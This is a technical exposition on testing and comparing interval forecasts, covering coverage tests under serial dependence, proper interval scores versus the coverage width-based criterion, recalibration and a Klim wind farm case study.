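In *Testing interval forecasts*, Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011) count misses in blocks. If an evaluator divides 720 reliable, independent 80% intervals into 36 blocks of 20, each block has four misses on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. When misses cluster, some blocks have many and others few, so the standard deviation is larger. It is 3.4 if the correlation between misses at lag *k* is 0.6^*k*. Their test compares the mean, the spread and, optionally, further features of the block counts with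 those of a binomial distribution. It can detect dependence at any lag shorter than a block.

Short test periods also cause problems because the chi-squared distribution is only an approximation. Dumitrescu and colleagues found that Christoffersen's combined test rejected reliable forecasts less often than intended when samples were small, especially with a nominal miss rate of 1%. Pajhede advises calculating p-values by simulation. The evaluator generates thousands of independent records with the nominal miss rate, and the p-value is the share whose test statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

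### Allowing for dependence

For multi-step forecasts, these tests can reject a reliable model. Pinson and colleagues argue that correlated errors invalidate the tests' significance levels, and cite a simulation in which a quantile forecast known to be reliable was rejected. In the example with 173 misses, the bias of −4.0 points is 2.7 standard errors from zero if the outcomes are independent. If it is normal at this lead time for outcomes k steps apart to have a correlation of 0.6^k, the bias is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. With that much dependence, a test at the 5% level would reject a reliable model about 33% of the time.

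Evaluators need a margin of error that accounts for the dependence between forecasts. The independence test doesn't solve the problem, because it would reject the same model for clustering in its misses that even an ideal forecaster cannot avoid.

Consistency bars can show such a margin on a reliability diagram. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced them for forecasts of event probabilities, using resampling to show how far the observed frequencies could stray from the diagonal if the forecasts were reliable. For independent interval forecasts, the binomial distribution gives the bars directly. With 720 forecasts, the 95% bar for 80% intervals runs from about 77% to 83% coverage.

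These bars are too short when hits are correlated. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, extend the approach to account for serial correlation. One way to construct such bars starts with the PIT values:

1. Convert the PIT values to a normal scale and estimate their correlation at each lag.
2. Simulate thousands of normal series with the same correlations and convert them back to values between 0 and 1.
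3. For 80% intervals, calculate the share of values between 0.1 and 0.9 in each simulated series. The middle 95% of these shares form the bar.

Block resampling requires no model of the correlation. The evaluator cuts the record of hits and misses into blocks of, say, 48 hours, draws 15 blocks at random with replacement, and calculates coverage over the resulting 720 hours. After thousands of repetitions, the standard deviation of these coverages estimates the standard error. Hits and misses within a block stay in their original order, which preserves most of the dependence. If the record covers many wind farms, each block should include all of them to preserve the correlation between farms as well.

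Longer blocks reduce the bias in the estimated standard error, but they also make the estimate noisier because there are fewer of them. If the correlation is 0.6 to the power of the lag, 12-hour blocks underestimate the standard error by about 8% on average, and 48-hour blocks by 2%. But a month contains only 15 blocks of 48 hours, so the estimate could easily be off by 20%. Blocks should be considerably longer than the lead time, so a month is very short for evaluating day-ahead forecasts.

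Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, uses the calibration hypothesis itself to deal with dependence. If a forecast one step ahead takes proper account of everything known when the forecaster issues it, its deviation has an expected value of zero whatever happened before. Successive deviations are then uncorrelated, even if the outcomes themselves are strongly correlated. For quantile forecasts at level τ, the test works as follows:

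1. Give each outcome a deviation of 1 − τ if it is at or below its quantile forecast, and −τ if it is above.
2. Sort the cases from the lowest quantile forecast to the highest and keep a running total of the deviations.
3. Find the largest absolute value of the running total and divide it by √[τ(1 − τ)N].

For reliable forecasts, the result behaves like the greatest distance a random walk reaches from its starting point. The result exceeds 2.24 about 5% of the time. For τ = 0.1 and 720 forecasts, the running total must therefore move more than 18 from zero to be significant at the 5% level.

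The sorting lets the test detect errors that cancel overall. Suppose outcomes fall below 2% of the 360 lowest quantile forecasts and 18% of the 360 highest. The overall quantile bias is zero, but the running total falls to about −29 halfway through, then returns to zero. In simulations with strongly correlated outcomes and 91 to 728 forecasts, Bröcker's test rejected reliable quantile forecasts 3.9% to 5.0% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

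Bröcker suggests splitting forecasts made L steps ahead into L series, each containing every Lth forecast. Each series then behaves like a series of one-step-ahead forecasts. The evaluator tests each series separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. The same split works with Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests. Bröcker notes that this method is conservative. It can also leave very little data in each series. A month of hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead gives 24 series of only 30 forecasts, so the tests would detect only large coverage errors.

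### Showing that a forecast is reliable

Even with the right standard error, a test that finds no significant bias doesn't show that the forecasts are reliable. Pinson and colleagues call such a result inconclusive. If the true coverage of a model's 80% intervals is 70%, an exact binomial test of 50 independent forecasts at the 5% level would detect the error only 43% of the time. If passing counted as proof of reliability, forecasters would benefit from short test periods, because errors are harder to detect with fewer forecasts.

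Pinson and colleagues note that rejecting the opposite hypothesis, that the method is unreliable, would support the conclusion that it is reliable. The hypothesis must state how large a bias counts as unreliable. An evaluator can try to rule out every bias of 3 points or more, for example, but no amount of data can rule out every nonzero bias, because the true bias could always be as small as 0.001 points.

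In an equivalence test, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the bias, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 percentage points, she can reject at the 5% level a bias of 3 points or more in either direction.

With 590 hits in 720 independent forecasts, the estimated bias is +1.9 points and the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to +4.3. The interval contains zero, so the ordinary test gives no evidence that the forecasts are unreliable. But it also extends beyond the tolerance of +3, so the equivalence test can't show that they are reliable either, and the test period is too short to decide between the two.

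A model with no true bias needs about 1,500 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of passing this equivalence test. If dependence divides the effective sample size by four, the model needs about 6,100 hourly forecasts, which take more than eight months to collect. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, collecting enough forecasts would take four times as long.

Over long test periods, ordinary tests can reject a model for a deviation that few users would care about. With 100,000 independent forecasts, the margin for 80% intervals is 0.25 points, so a test would reject a model with 80.3% coverage. Valentin therefore proposes checks that tolerate small deviations, up to a limit that engineers set in advance. For safety-critical systems, he also recommends one-sided tests that reject only intervals that are too narrow. With 720 independent forecasts, such a test rejects 80% intervals if their bias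 is below about −2.5 points.

Even with a tolerance, the burden of proof depends on the null hypothesis. A short test period favours the forecaster if the null hypothesis is that the bias is within the tolerance. Testing the null hypothesis that the bias is outside the tolerance seems better when a user has to decide whether to rely on the intervals, because the forecaster then needs enough data to pass.

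### Testing many levels at once

Testing several nominal levels raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing several groups does. In Valentin's example, ten levels are each tested at 5%. If the tests were independent, a reliable model would fail at least one of them 40% of the time. The true figure is lower because the tests use the same outcomes, and an outcome outside the 90% interval is also outside the 80% interval. For reliable forecasts, hits at these two levels have a correlation of 0.67.

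The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten levels, each is judged miscalibrated only if its p-value is below 0.5%, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to at most 5% however the levels are correlated. With 720 independent forecasts, the margin at the 80% level grows from 2.9 to 4.2 points.

Valentin also mentions Holm's refinement, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. This can identify more of the levels at which the intervals are unreliable, but it doesn't change the overall verdict, because both methods reject the model only if the smallest p-value is below 0.5%.

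Valentin recommends replacing the separate tests with a single test on folded PIT values. If u is an outcome's PIT value, the folded value is |2u − 1|, which is the nominal coverage of the narrowest central interval that contains the outcome. For example, an outcome at the 0.95 quantile has a folded value of 0.9 because it lies on the edge of the 90% interval. The share of folded values at or below c is therefore the empirical coverage at level c.

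With 720 independent forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the model if the largest absolute coverage bias at any level exceeds 5.1 points. This limit is the same at every level, although chance deviations are much smaller at high levels. If 95% intervals contain only 91% of outcomes, misses are 80% more common than stated, but the bias of −4 points is too small for this test to detect. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests gives a margin of about 2.3 points at the 95% level, so a test with that margin would detect the error. An evaluator who cares mainly about high levels should test those separately.

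Folding also combines the two tails, so the test would probably miss the error in the earlier example, where 17.4% of outcomes fell below the interval and 2.6% above. The same test would find this error if applied to the original PIT values, because it would then use the largest quantile bias.

### Comparing the coverage of two models

When two models forecast the same outcomes, their hits are usually correlated, because a surprising outcome tends to fall outside both intervals. The evaluator should therefore compare the models outcome by outcome. Suppose two models issue 80% intervals for the same 720 hours:

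| | Model B hits | Model B misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A hits | 550 | 40 |
| Model A misses | 12 | 118 |

Model A has 590 hits and model B has 562, a difference in coverage of 3.9 percentage points. If the evaluator treated the two coverages as independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points and the result would not be significant.

But the models disagree on only 52 outcomes, and the other 668 contribute nothing to the difference. If a is the number of outcomes that only model A covers and b the number that only model B covers, the standard error of the difference for independent hours is

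SE of difference = √[a + b − (a − b)² / N] / N.

Here a is 40 and b is 12, so the standard error is 1.0 point and the difference is now 3.9 standard errors from zero. McNemar's test, which uses only the 52 disagreements, gives the same result. If the models had equal true coverage, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split as uneven as 40 to 12 would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

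Dependence over time also affects this comparison. To account for it, the evaluator can subtract model B's mark from model A's for each hour, giving 1, 0 or −1, and estimate the standard error of the average difference by block resampling. If dependence doubled the standard error, the difference in this example would be barely significant.

Two models can also differ significantly in coverage and be equally reliable. Model A's bias is +1.9 points and model B's is −1.9, so both are equally far from nominal coverage. To compare reliability, the evaluator should test the difference between the absolute biases by resampling the same blocks for both models, calculating each model's absolute bias in every resample, and seeing how much the difference varies. This works best when the biases are clearly different from zero, because noise inflates an absolute bias close to zero.

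Testing each model separately instead of making this comparison is a mistake. With 720 independent forecasts, a bias of −3.1 points is significant for 80% intervals and a bias of −2.7 points is not, although the two differ by only three outcomes.

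## Comparing models by coverage, interval width and proper scores

A forecaster can get a coverage bias of exactly zero by mixing intervals that always contain the outcome with intervals that always miss it. In a test period of 720 hours, her 80% intervals could span the whole possible range in 576 hours and miss the outcome in the other 144. A perfect forecaster's coverage varies by chance, and if outcomes are independent, exactly 576 of their 720 intervals will contain the outcome in only about 4% of test periods. In the other 96%, an evaluator who ranks forecasters by the size of their coverage bias will rank the perfect forecaster below the one who mixed intervals.

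The same problem arises in a milder form when the intervals haven't been manipulated, since a model that uses informative predictors and one that doesn't can both be reliable. To choose between them, an evaluator has to compare the widths of their intervals.

### Interval width

The usual measure of sharpness is the mean interval width. If lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds for outcome i, it is

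W(c) = [(u₁ − l₁) + (u₂ − l₂) + … + (u_N − l_N)] / N.

Interval width has the same units as the outcome, so an evaluator must rescale it before averaging over several wind farms or time series. Adler and colleagues divide each width by the distance between the same two quantiles of the outcomes. A scaled width of 1 means the intervals are as wide as a climatological forecaster's. In the simulation with six forecasters, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals would have a scaled width of about 3.29/4.65 = 0.71.

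A few very wide intervals can dominate the mean width. Adaptive conformal inference sometimes gives an infinitely wide interval, and a single one makes the mean infinite. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for conformal forecasts of time series, plots the median width instead. The median avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how wide the widest intervals are.

Gneiting and colleagues' principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration means discarding the unreliable models, then choosing the one with the narrowest intervals. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) explain why in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. If two sets of intervals are both reliable, the narrower set is presumably based on more valuable information.

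The rule doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) compares widths provided that coverage is "satisfactory", which evaluators could interpret differently. Schweizer and colleagues use a stricter criterion, calling intervals valid only if empirical coverage is at least nominal coverage. But a perfect forecaster would fall below nominal coverage by chance in about 48% of test periods with 720 independent 80% intervals, so a forecaster who wants to be sure of passing has to make her intervals too wide.

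The rule also doesn't rank models that fail it. Askanazi and colleagues show that it amounts to an unlimited penalty for covering too few outcomes, so a model with 79.9% coverage ranks no higher than one with 40%. They consider limiting the penalty by trading coverage off against width, for example by treating one missing percentage point of coverage like 1% of extra width.

That rate would be too low for normally distributed outcomes. Lowering coverage from 95% to 94% makes a normal interval 4% narrower, so a forecaster would gain by doing so. The interval narrows by 2.2% when coverage falls from 80% to 79%, and by 9.7% when it falls from 99% to 98%. These figures differ for other distributions, so setting the right rate requires knowing the distribution.

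These figures do help with a rough comparison. Suppose model A has 80% coverage and a mean width of 10 MW, while model B has 77% coverage and a mean width of 8.8 MW. If B's errors are normal and equally variable at all times, making its intervals 6.8% wider would raise its coverage to 80% and its mean width to 9.4 MW, still below A's. Model B therefore appears more informative, despite its bias.

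Methods also differ in how conservative their intervals are by design. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) warns that one could present any method with more conservative intervals as having better conditional coverage "based on a few plots". Coverage plots should therefore always be shown with the interval widths.

### Criteria that combine coverage and width

Many engineers prefer a single number. Khosravi and co-authors introduced the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) in 2010 and used it for electricity load, prices and wind power. With coverage bias B written as a fraction, it is

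- CWC = W if B is zero or positive
- CWC = W × [1 + exp(−ηB)] if B is negative,

where W is the mean width and η is a positive number that the evaluator chooses. Lower values are better.

The criterion jumps when the bias falls below zero. With 720 intervals at the 80% level, 576 hits give a CWC equal to the mean width, but 575 hits give more than twice the mean width, whatever the value of η. Losing that one hit raises the criterion more than doubling the width of every interval would. At a bias of −3 points, the criterion is 2.3 times the mean width if η is 10 and 21 times if η is 100.

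*Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) raises a more basic objection to the CWC. The score is not proper, so a forecaster can improve it by reporting something she does not believe. In the paper's example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and are most common near the ends, with density 12(x − ½)². The true central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983. It has no coverage bias, so its CWC is its width, 0.966.

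A forecaster can beat this by giving the whole range from 0 to 1 in a random 90% of cases and the single value 0.5 in the rest. Her coverage is also 90%, but her mean width and CWC are both only 0.9. The rule of choosing the narrowest reliable intervals also fails here, because it too depends only on average coverage and average width.

Khosravi and co-authors had also used the criterion to tune their models, which makes the flaw more serious because tuning can exploit any weakness in the criterion. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) published a reply, *Closure to the Discussion of "Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts"*, but the counterexample is simple arithmetic and still holds.

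A plain sum of width and coverage has a different problem, which Askanazi and colleagues call Casella's paradox. A forecaster can get a better score by giving a single point instead of an interval when the outcome is most uncertain. Suppose the score adds 0.1 for each megawatt of width and subtracts 1 if the interval contains the outcome, so lower scores are better. For normal outcomes with a standard deviation of 2 MW, the true 80% interval is 5.1 MW wide and scores 0.51 − 0.80 = −0.29 on average. A single point has no width and almost never contains the outcome, so it scores about 0, and the interval is better. If the standard deviation is 4 MW, the interval scores 1.03 − 0.80 = +0.23 on average, and the single point is better.

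Askanazi and colleagues tried several such formulas for comparing two sets of intervals when the evaluator knows their nominal coverage but not which quantiles the forecasters used as bounds. They conclude that the comparison is "difficult, and perhaps unsolvable", and suggest asking for full predictive distributions instead.

Brehmer and Gneiting confirm part of this pessimism. Besides their result for shortest intervals, they show that no proper score exists if the instruction is only to give some interval with 80% coverage. Their argument can be put in terms of two intervals, I and J, and two distributions:

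1. Under both distributions, I contains the outcome with probability 80%. J does so with a probability above 80% under one distribution and below 80% under the other.
2. Under either distribution, I is a correct answer and J is not, so a proper score must have a lower expected penalty for I.
3. In some mixture of the two distributions, J has exactly 80% coverage. I and J are then both correct and must have the same expected penalty.
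4. But the expected penalty under a mixture is an average of the penalties under its parts, so it is still lower for I. This is a contradiction.

The difficulty disappears if everyone agrees in advance to forecast central intervals, because their bounds are quantiles at known levels.

### The interval score

The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, is the width of the interval plus a penalty for missing:

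score = width + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the nearest bound.

The distance is zero if the outcome lies inside the interval. For 80% intervals, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance adds 10 to the score. If an 80% interval runs from 20 to 50 and the outcome is 55, the score is 30 + 10 × 5 = 80. An interval from 5 to 65 contains the same outcome and scores 60, so here the wider interval is better. If the outcome had been 40, the scores would have been 30 and 60. The two intervals tie at an outcome of 53.

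A forecaster gets the best average score by reporting her true central interval. Raising the upper bound by a tiny amount adds that amount to the width in every case, but reduces the penalty by ten times as much whenever the outcome lies above the bound. This improves her average score if the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%, and worsens it if the chance is less. The best upper bound is therefore the 0.9 quantile, which the outcome exceeds with a probability of 10%. By the same reasoning, the best lower bound is the 0.1 quantile. Statisticians call the score consistent for the central interval for this reason.

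The trick that beats the CWC does not work with the interval score. In Pinson and Tastu's example, the true 90% interval has an expected score of 0.98. The forecaster who mixes the whole range with a single value scores 1 when giving the whole range and 7.5 on average when giving a single value, or 1.65 overall.

Other consistent scores exist, but Brehmer and Gneiting show that practical requirements nearly always leave only the interval score. If misses above and below the interval must count equally, and adding the same number to the bounds and the outcome must not change the score, then every score in the standard family of consistent scores for central intervals is equivalent to the interval score. Modifying it therefore requires care. Schweizer and colleagues modify it to favour wider intervals over larger misses when coverage is far too low, but penalising misses more heavily generally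 makes the interval with the best expected score wider than the central interval.

The interval score is suitable only for central intervals. Askanazi and colleagues illustrate this with a beta distribution concentrated near zero and 75% intervals. The table adds the true central interval to their two examples:

| Interval | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest with 75% coverage | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
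| Central | 0.17 | 75% | 0.26 |
| Central, with both bounds moved up | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |

The third interval is wider than the shortest one and has the wrong coverage, but it scores better. (Without rounding, the central interval scores better than it, at 0.255 against 0.262.) Askanazi and colleagues regard this as a defect of the score. It seems fairer to say that the first forecaster answered a different question, which is a good reason to tell forecasters the quantile levels beforehand.

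Interval width also depends on the scale of the quantity. An interval of 8 to 12 has a width of 4, and one of 800,000 to 1,200,000 has a width of 400,000, although the relative uncertainty is the same. The second would dominate an average of the two. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast quantities, therefore takes logarithms of the bounds and the outcome before scoring, which gives both intervals a width of 0.41. Central intervals remain central on the logarithmic scale, so the score is still proper. This only works for positive quantities, so it can't be used for the output of a wind farm that sometimes produces nothing.

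The mean score also splits into the mean width, the penalties for outcomes above the interval and the penalties for outcomes below it. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (Becker, Krüger and Schienle, 2025) uses this split for forecasts of growth and inflation. For growth in the following year, outcomes below the interval contributed the most, and the 2020 recession had an especially large effect. Coverage bias counts that recession as one miss per forecast, the same as a near miss.

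In practice, a method can have good coverage but a poor score. Lipiecki and Uniejewski compared seven methods over five years of hourly German electricity prices. Basic conformal prediction had good coverage but unbalanced tails, and for a given hour and day, the width of its intervals did not depend on the predicted price. Its score was the worst of the seven, 15% above the best method's for 80% intervals and 22% above it for 90% intervals.

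### Testing a difference in scores

A difference between two mean scores can be due to chance, so evaluators usually check it with the Diebold–Mariano test. They subtract model B's score from model A's for each outcome, average these differences, and divide the average by its standard error. If the models are equally good and the test period is long, the result lies between −1.96 and +1.96 about 95% of the time.

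Suppose the mean difference over 720 hours is 0.30 MW and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 4 MW. If they are independent, the standard error is 4/√720 = 0.149 MW and the mean is 2.0 standard errors from zero, which is just significant. But if differences k hours apart have a correlation of 0.6^k, the standard error doubles and the mean is only 1.0 standard error from zero. Evaluators commonly use the Newey–West estimator, which estimates these correlations from the data and gives less weight to longer lags.

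Interval scores make such tests weak, because a few large misses can account for most of the variation. Becker and colleagues compared their method with three others for two variables and four lead times, 24 tests in total. They first averaged the scores over the seven countries, whose economies tend to move together. Only four tests found a significant difference, all favouring their method and all for growth at long lead times. With 24 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. They evaluated only 2013 to 2023 and note that the tests had little power, so the other 20 results are not evidence that the methods are equally good.

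Lipiecki and Uniejewski had much more data. They used a related test that also accounts for whether the better method could have been predicted in advance. They found no significant difference between the two best methods, but their proposed method was significantly better than both methods that had good coverage and unbalanced tails.

### Uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration

A mean interval score doesn't show why one model beats another. Allen and colleagues address this by splitting it into three terms:

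mean score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

The calculation compares the model's intervals with two alternatives:

1. The evaluator takes the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of all outcomes in the test period and uses them as a constant interval. Its mean score is the uncertainty, which is the same for every model.
2. She recalibrates the model's intervals by isotonic regression. This replaces their bounds with those that give the lowest total score on the test data, provided that the new bounds preserve the order of the intervals.
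3. Discrimination is the improvement from the constant interval to the recalibrated ones. Miscalibration is the improvement from the original intervals to the recalibrated ones.

For example, if the constant interval scores 10, the model 7 and its recalibrated intervals 6, then discrimination is 10 − 6 = 4 and miscalibration is 7 − 6 = 1. The model's score is therefore 10 − 4 + 1 = 7. When miscalibration exceeds discrimination, the model scores worse than the constant interval.

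The recalibration uses only the order of the intervals. If a model's bounds are all 5 MW too high, subtracting 5 MW would not change the order, so the whole error counts as miscalibration. A model that gives high intervals for low outcomes and low intervals for high outcomes is scored as having no discrimination, even if a user could extract perfect information by reversing the order of its forecasts. Allen and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter in real applications.

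The method needs an effective sample of about 500 cases because the regression must estimate two quantiles for each part of the order. Clustered errors reduce the effective sample, so a month of hourly forecasts may be far too short. Nested intervals also reduce it because they can't be ordered. Since the regression uses the test data themselves, it fits some noise, so even an ideal forecaster gets a measured miscalibration slightly above zero.

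Allen and colleagues applied this to the 90% intervals for Facebook comments discussed earlier. They also applied it to intervals from the same eight methods on two smaller datasets. One covers bike rentals in Washington (2,178 test cases), and the other is STAR, a study of class sizes in Tennessee schools (433 test cases, fewer than the recommended 500). Coverage was between 87% and 91% in every case.

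On STAR, the scores were similar, from 0.22 to 0.28, but for most methods miscalibration was larger than discrimination, so giving every student the same interval would have scored better. Allen and colleagues suggest that the methods had too little training data, which would explain why simple ridge regression did better than the neural networks.

Scores differed much more on the other two datasets. The table shows four of the methods. The conformalised network uses separate data to adjust a network's quantile forecasts to the right coverage.

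| Method | Bike: coverage | Bike: width | Bike: score | Facebook: coverage | Facebook: width | Facebook: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge regression | 89% | 2.21 | 3.30 | 90% | 3.72 | 12.59 |
| Random forests | 89% | 0.71 | 1.19 | 91% | 1.87 | 9.26 |
| Conformalised quantile network | 90% | 0.59 | 0.93 | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 |

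On the bike data, the conformalised network and the quantile network have the same coverage and mean width, but the conformalised network's score is 18% higher, which is worse. On the Facebook data, the conformalised network has the narrowest intervals and exactly nominal coverage, so the rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration would select it, but the quantile network has a much better score. The average penalty, which is the score minus the width, is 6.17 − 1.11 = 5.06 for the conformalised network and 2.77 for the quantile network, so the conformalised network's misses were about twice as far from the interval.

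The decomposition shows that the ridge methods had the least discrimination. The other methods had similar discrimination and differed mainly in miscalibration, which was lowest for the two quantile networks. Every method had some miscalibration, although all of them would have passed a coverage check.

The Facebook results deserve some caution because only about 60% of the pairs of intervals from the two quantile networks could be put in order. Many posts also received no comments, so outcomes often equalled the lower bound. Even after recalibration, the quantile network's coverage was 35% without outcomes on the bounds and 97% with them.

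Allen and colleagues conclude that a narrower interval reliably means a more informative forecast only among auto-calibrated forecasts. Among forecasts that have the right average coverage but are not auto-calibrated, width is not directly connected to accuracy.

### Reporting coverage alongside a score

Researchers who study calibration worry, conversely, that a good score can hide poor coverage. Adler and colleagues point out that the interval score and similar measures mix calibration with sharpness. On blood glucose data, the weighted quantile loss, a rescaled average of quantile scores, was closely related to the error of the point forecasts. Using this loss to measure calibration would have made ARIMA, a classical statistical model, look best calibrated, but their calibration error did not support that conclusion. They therefore report calibration error and interval width separately.

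The interval score depends little on coverage. If outcomes are normally distributed and a forecaster states a standard deviation that is 20% too small, her 80% intervals contain only 69.5% of outcomes, but her expected score is 3.7% worse than with the correct standard deviation. A calibrated forecaster whose errors are 10% larger has an expected score that is 10% worse. A model can therefore have the better score even though its 80% intervals miss about 30% of outcomes.

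Becker and colleagues build intervals around the International Monetary Fund's point forecasts from the errors of the previous 11 years. One version uses the absolute sizes of the errors, which makes the interval symmetric around the forecast, and the other keeps their signs. The two versions had similar interval scores on the data used to design the method, but the symmetric version had better coverage, sometimes by about 10 percentage points, which is partly why they chose it.

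The argument for proper scores is that coverage and width alone cannot settle which model is better. Pinson and colleagues call decisions about whether reliability is acceptable and which sharpness is better "subjective". At Klim, judging by reliability and sharpness favoured one method, while the score favoured the other.

It seems best to rank models by the score and to use the coverage bias to decide whether to trust their stated probabilities.

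### Recalibrating before comparing

Much of the conflict between coverage and score disappears if the evaluator first corrects each model's reliability. Recalibration can often fix a wrong spread with little effort, but it cannot add information that a model lacks. The result of comparing uncorrected models may therefore depend on a fault that is quick to fix.

Consider three models of a wind farm's output with normally distributed errors. Model A states its uncertainty correctly, while models B and C have smaller errors but state a standard deviation that is 20% and 40% too small. Their 80% intervals have these properties in the long run:

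| Model | Standard deviation of errors (MW) | Coverage bias (points) | Mean width (MW) | Interval score | Score after recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 25.6 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| B | 9 | −10.5 | 18.5 | 32.7 | 31.6 |
| C | 9.5 | −24.2 | 14.6 | 38.7 | 33.3 |

Model A has the smallest coverage bias, model B has the best score, and model C has the narrowest intervals. C has the worst score before recalibration but a better score than A afterwards, because its errors are smaller than A's and only its stated spread was wrong.

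*Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) describes a common recalibration method that relabels the quantiles. The evaluator finds the quantile level at which 10% of past outcomes fell below the forecast. For model B, this level is 0.055. She then uses B's 0.055 and 0.945 quantile forecasts as the lower and upper bounds of future 80% intervals. In practice, she estimates the whole relationship between stated and observed levels with a smooth or stepwise curve that never decreases.

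The curve almost automatically makes the forecasts roughly calibrated on the data used to fit it, so the correction has to be tested on new data. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) fits the correction on January to June 2021 and tests it on July to December. Before the correction, 4.3% of outcomes fell below the 5% quantile forecast and 93.8% below the 95% one. Afterwards, the shares were 5.0% and 95.1%. The coverage bias of the 90% interval changed only from −0.5 to +0.1 points, because both quantile forecasts had been too low and their biases largely cancelled.

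A fair comparison therefore needs three separate periods: one to fit the models, one to fit the corrections and one to compare the results. The periods should follow one another in time. A random split would put neighbouring hours in different sets and make the correction look better than it is. All models should get the same kind of correction, fitted on the same period.

The correction also needs enough data. With 100 independent forecasts, the observed coverage of reliable 80% intervals can easily be off by 5 points or more, and recalibration would add that error to a model that had no coverage bias. A single correction for all forecasts also doesn't remove errors that differ between lead times or seasons. Even after recalibration, width alone isn't enough to compare models, since the two networks on the bike data had equal coverage and width but different scores. The evaluator should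 still compare the recalibrated models by their interval scores and report each model's original coverage bias next to them.

Recalibrating models before comparing them is a mistake if users will not be able to recalibrate them. Someone who applies a pretrained model to a new product with no sales history, for example, has no past errors to use for recalibration. For that user, model C's 80% intervals would contain 56% of outcomes, and the relevant comparison is between the uncorrected models.

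## Two wind power comparisons that used coverage bias

Two studies, published ten years apart, used coverage bias to choose between wind power models. Pinson and colleagues compared two methods at the Klim wind farm over almost two years. Lin and colleagues compared a combined model with its three components at five wind farms, but tested them on only one month of data.

### Klim, 2001–2003

Pinson and colleagues had hourly output and point forecasts for Klim from March 2001 to April 2003. The point forecasts came from WPPT, a tool that combines weather forecasts with recent output. They compared two ways of turning a point forecast into a predictive distribution. Adapted resampling builds the distribution from past errors in similar conditions. Adaptive quantile regression fits each quantile directly as a function of predicted power and updates the fit as new outcomes arrive. Both methods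 took predicted power as their only input and used a separate model for each lead time, with a memory of 300 observations.

The first three months of data were used to initialize the models. After missing and suspicious values were removed, the remaining 23 months gave 14,685 forecast series, covering about seven eighths of the hours. Each series extended 43 hours ahead, with 18 quantile forecasts per hour that formed the bounds of the nine central intervals.

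Averaged over all quantile levels and lead times, the quantile bias was −0.218 points for adapted resampling and −0.082 for quantile regression. (The original figures have the opposite sign.) Both could be due to chance, because the 95% margin for such an average at a single lead time is about 0.5 points even if the hours are independent. Pinson and colleagues also found that the distributions were slightly too narrow, which the averages don't show. The largest biases were at the 5% and 10% levels, where the quantiles were too low with resampling and too high with regression. Neither method became less reliable at longer lead times.

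The two methods also produced intervals of similar width. One hour ahead, the 90% intervals from both methods had an average width of 19% of the farm's capacity, or 4 MW. Resampling gave narrower intervals at low nominal levels, and regression gave narrower intervals at high nominal levels.

To decide between the methods, the study added up the quantile scores at all 18 levels and reversed the sign, so that higher is better and a perfect forecast scores zero. Quantile regression scored −0.64 and adapted resampling −0.65, a difference of about 1.5%, though with rounding it could be anywhere from 0 to 3%. Regression did slightly better at all 43 lead times, but these results are not independent, because the same weather affects all of them.

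### The puzzle at the 50% level

For 50% intervals, adapted resampling was more reliable and sharper, but quantile regression had the better score. Because quantile regression's intervals were wider, observations must have fallen outside them less often or by smaller amounts.

Pinson and colleagues say this is partly because judging reliability and sharpness from diagrams is subjective, and partly because overall averages hide how the methods behave in different conditions. They therefore sorted the forecasts by predicted power and split them into ten equal groups, each with about 1,470 forecasts per lead time.

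In the second-lowest group, where WPPT predicted between 0.3 and 0.9 MW, the quantile bias reached 16 points for resampling and 10 points for regression, in opposite directions. Resampling put the low quantiles too close to zero, so too few outcomes fell below them. A shortfall of 16 points is only possible at the 20% level or above, because a share of outcomes can't be negative. If it occurred at 20%, only 4% of outcomes fell below that quantile forecast. These biases are far too large to be due to chance, but they are not visible in the overall figure of 0.218.

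Quantile regression was more reliable in seven of the ten groups, and Pinson and colleagues conclude that this explains its better score. Greater reliability can only be part of the explanation, for two reasons.

First, the biases at low power hardly affect the score, because the quantile forecasts there are close to the true quantiles in megawatts. A quantile forecast that is 0.1 MW too low and has a bias of 16 percentage points worsens the average quantile score by at most 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.016 MW, while the average score over all forecasts was about 0.76 MW. Pinson and colleagues note that the two methods scored almost the same for low quantiles in this group.

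Second, within the group of forecasts where predicted power was between 38% and 53% of capacity, resampling was again more reliable and sharper, yet regression again had a slightly better score. Predicted power was evidently not the only condition that mattered. Grouping by wind direction or season might have explained more, but the study did not include these groupings.

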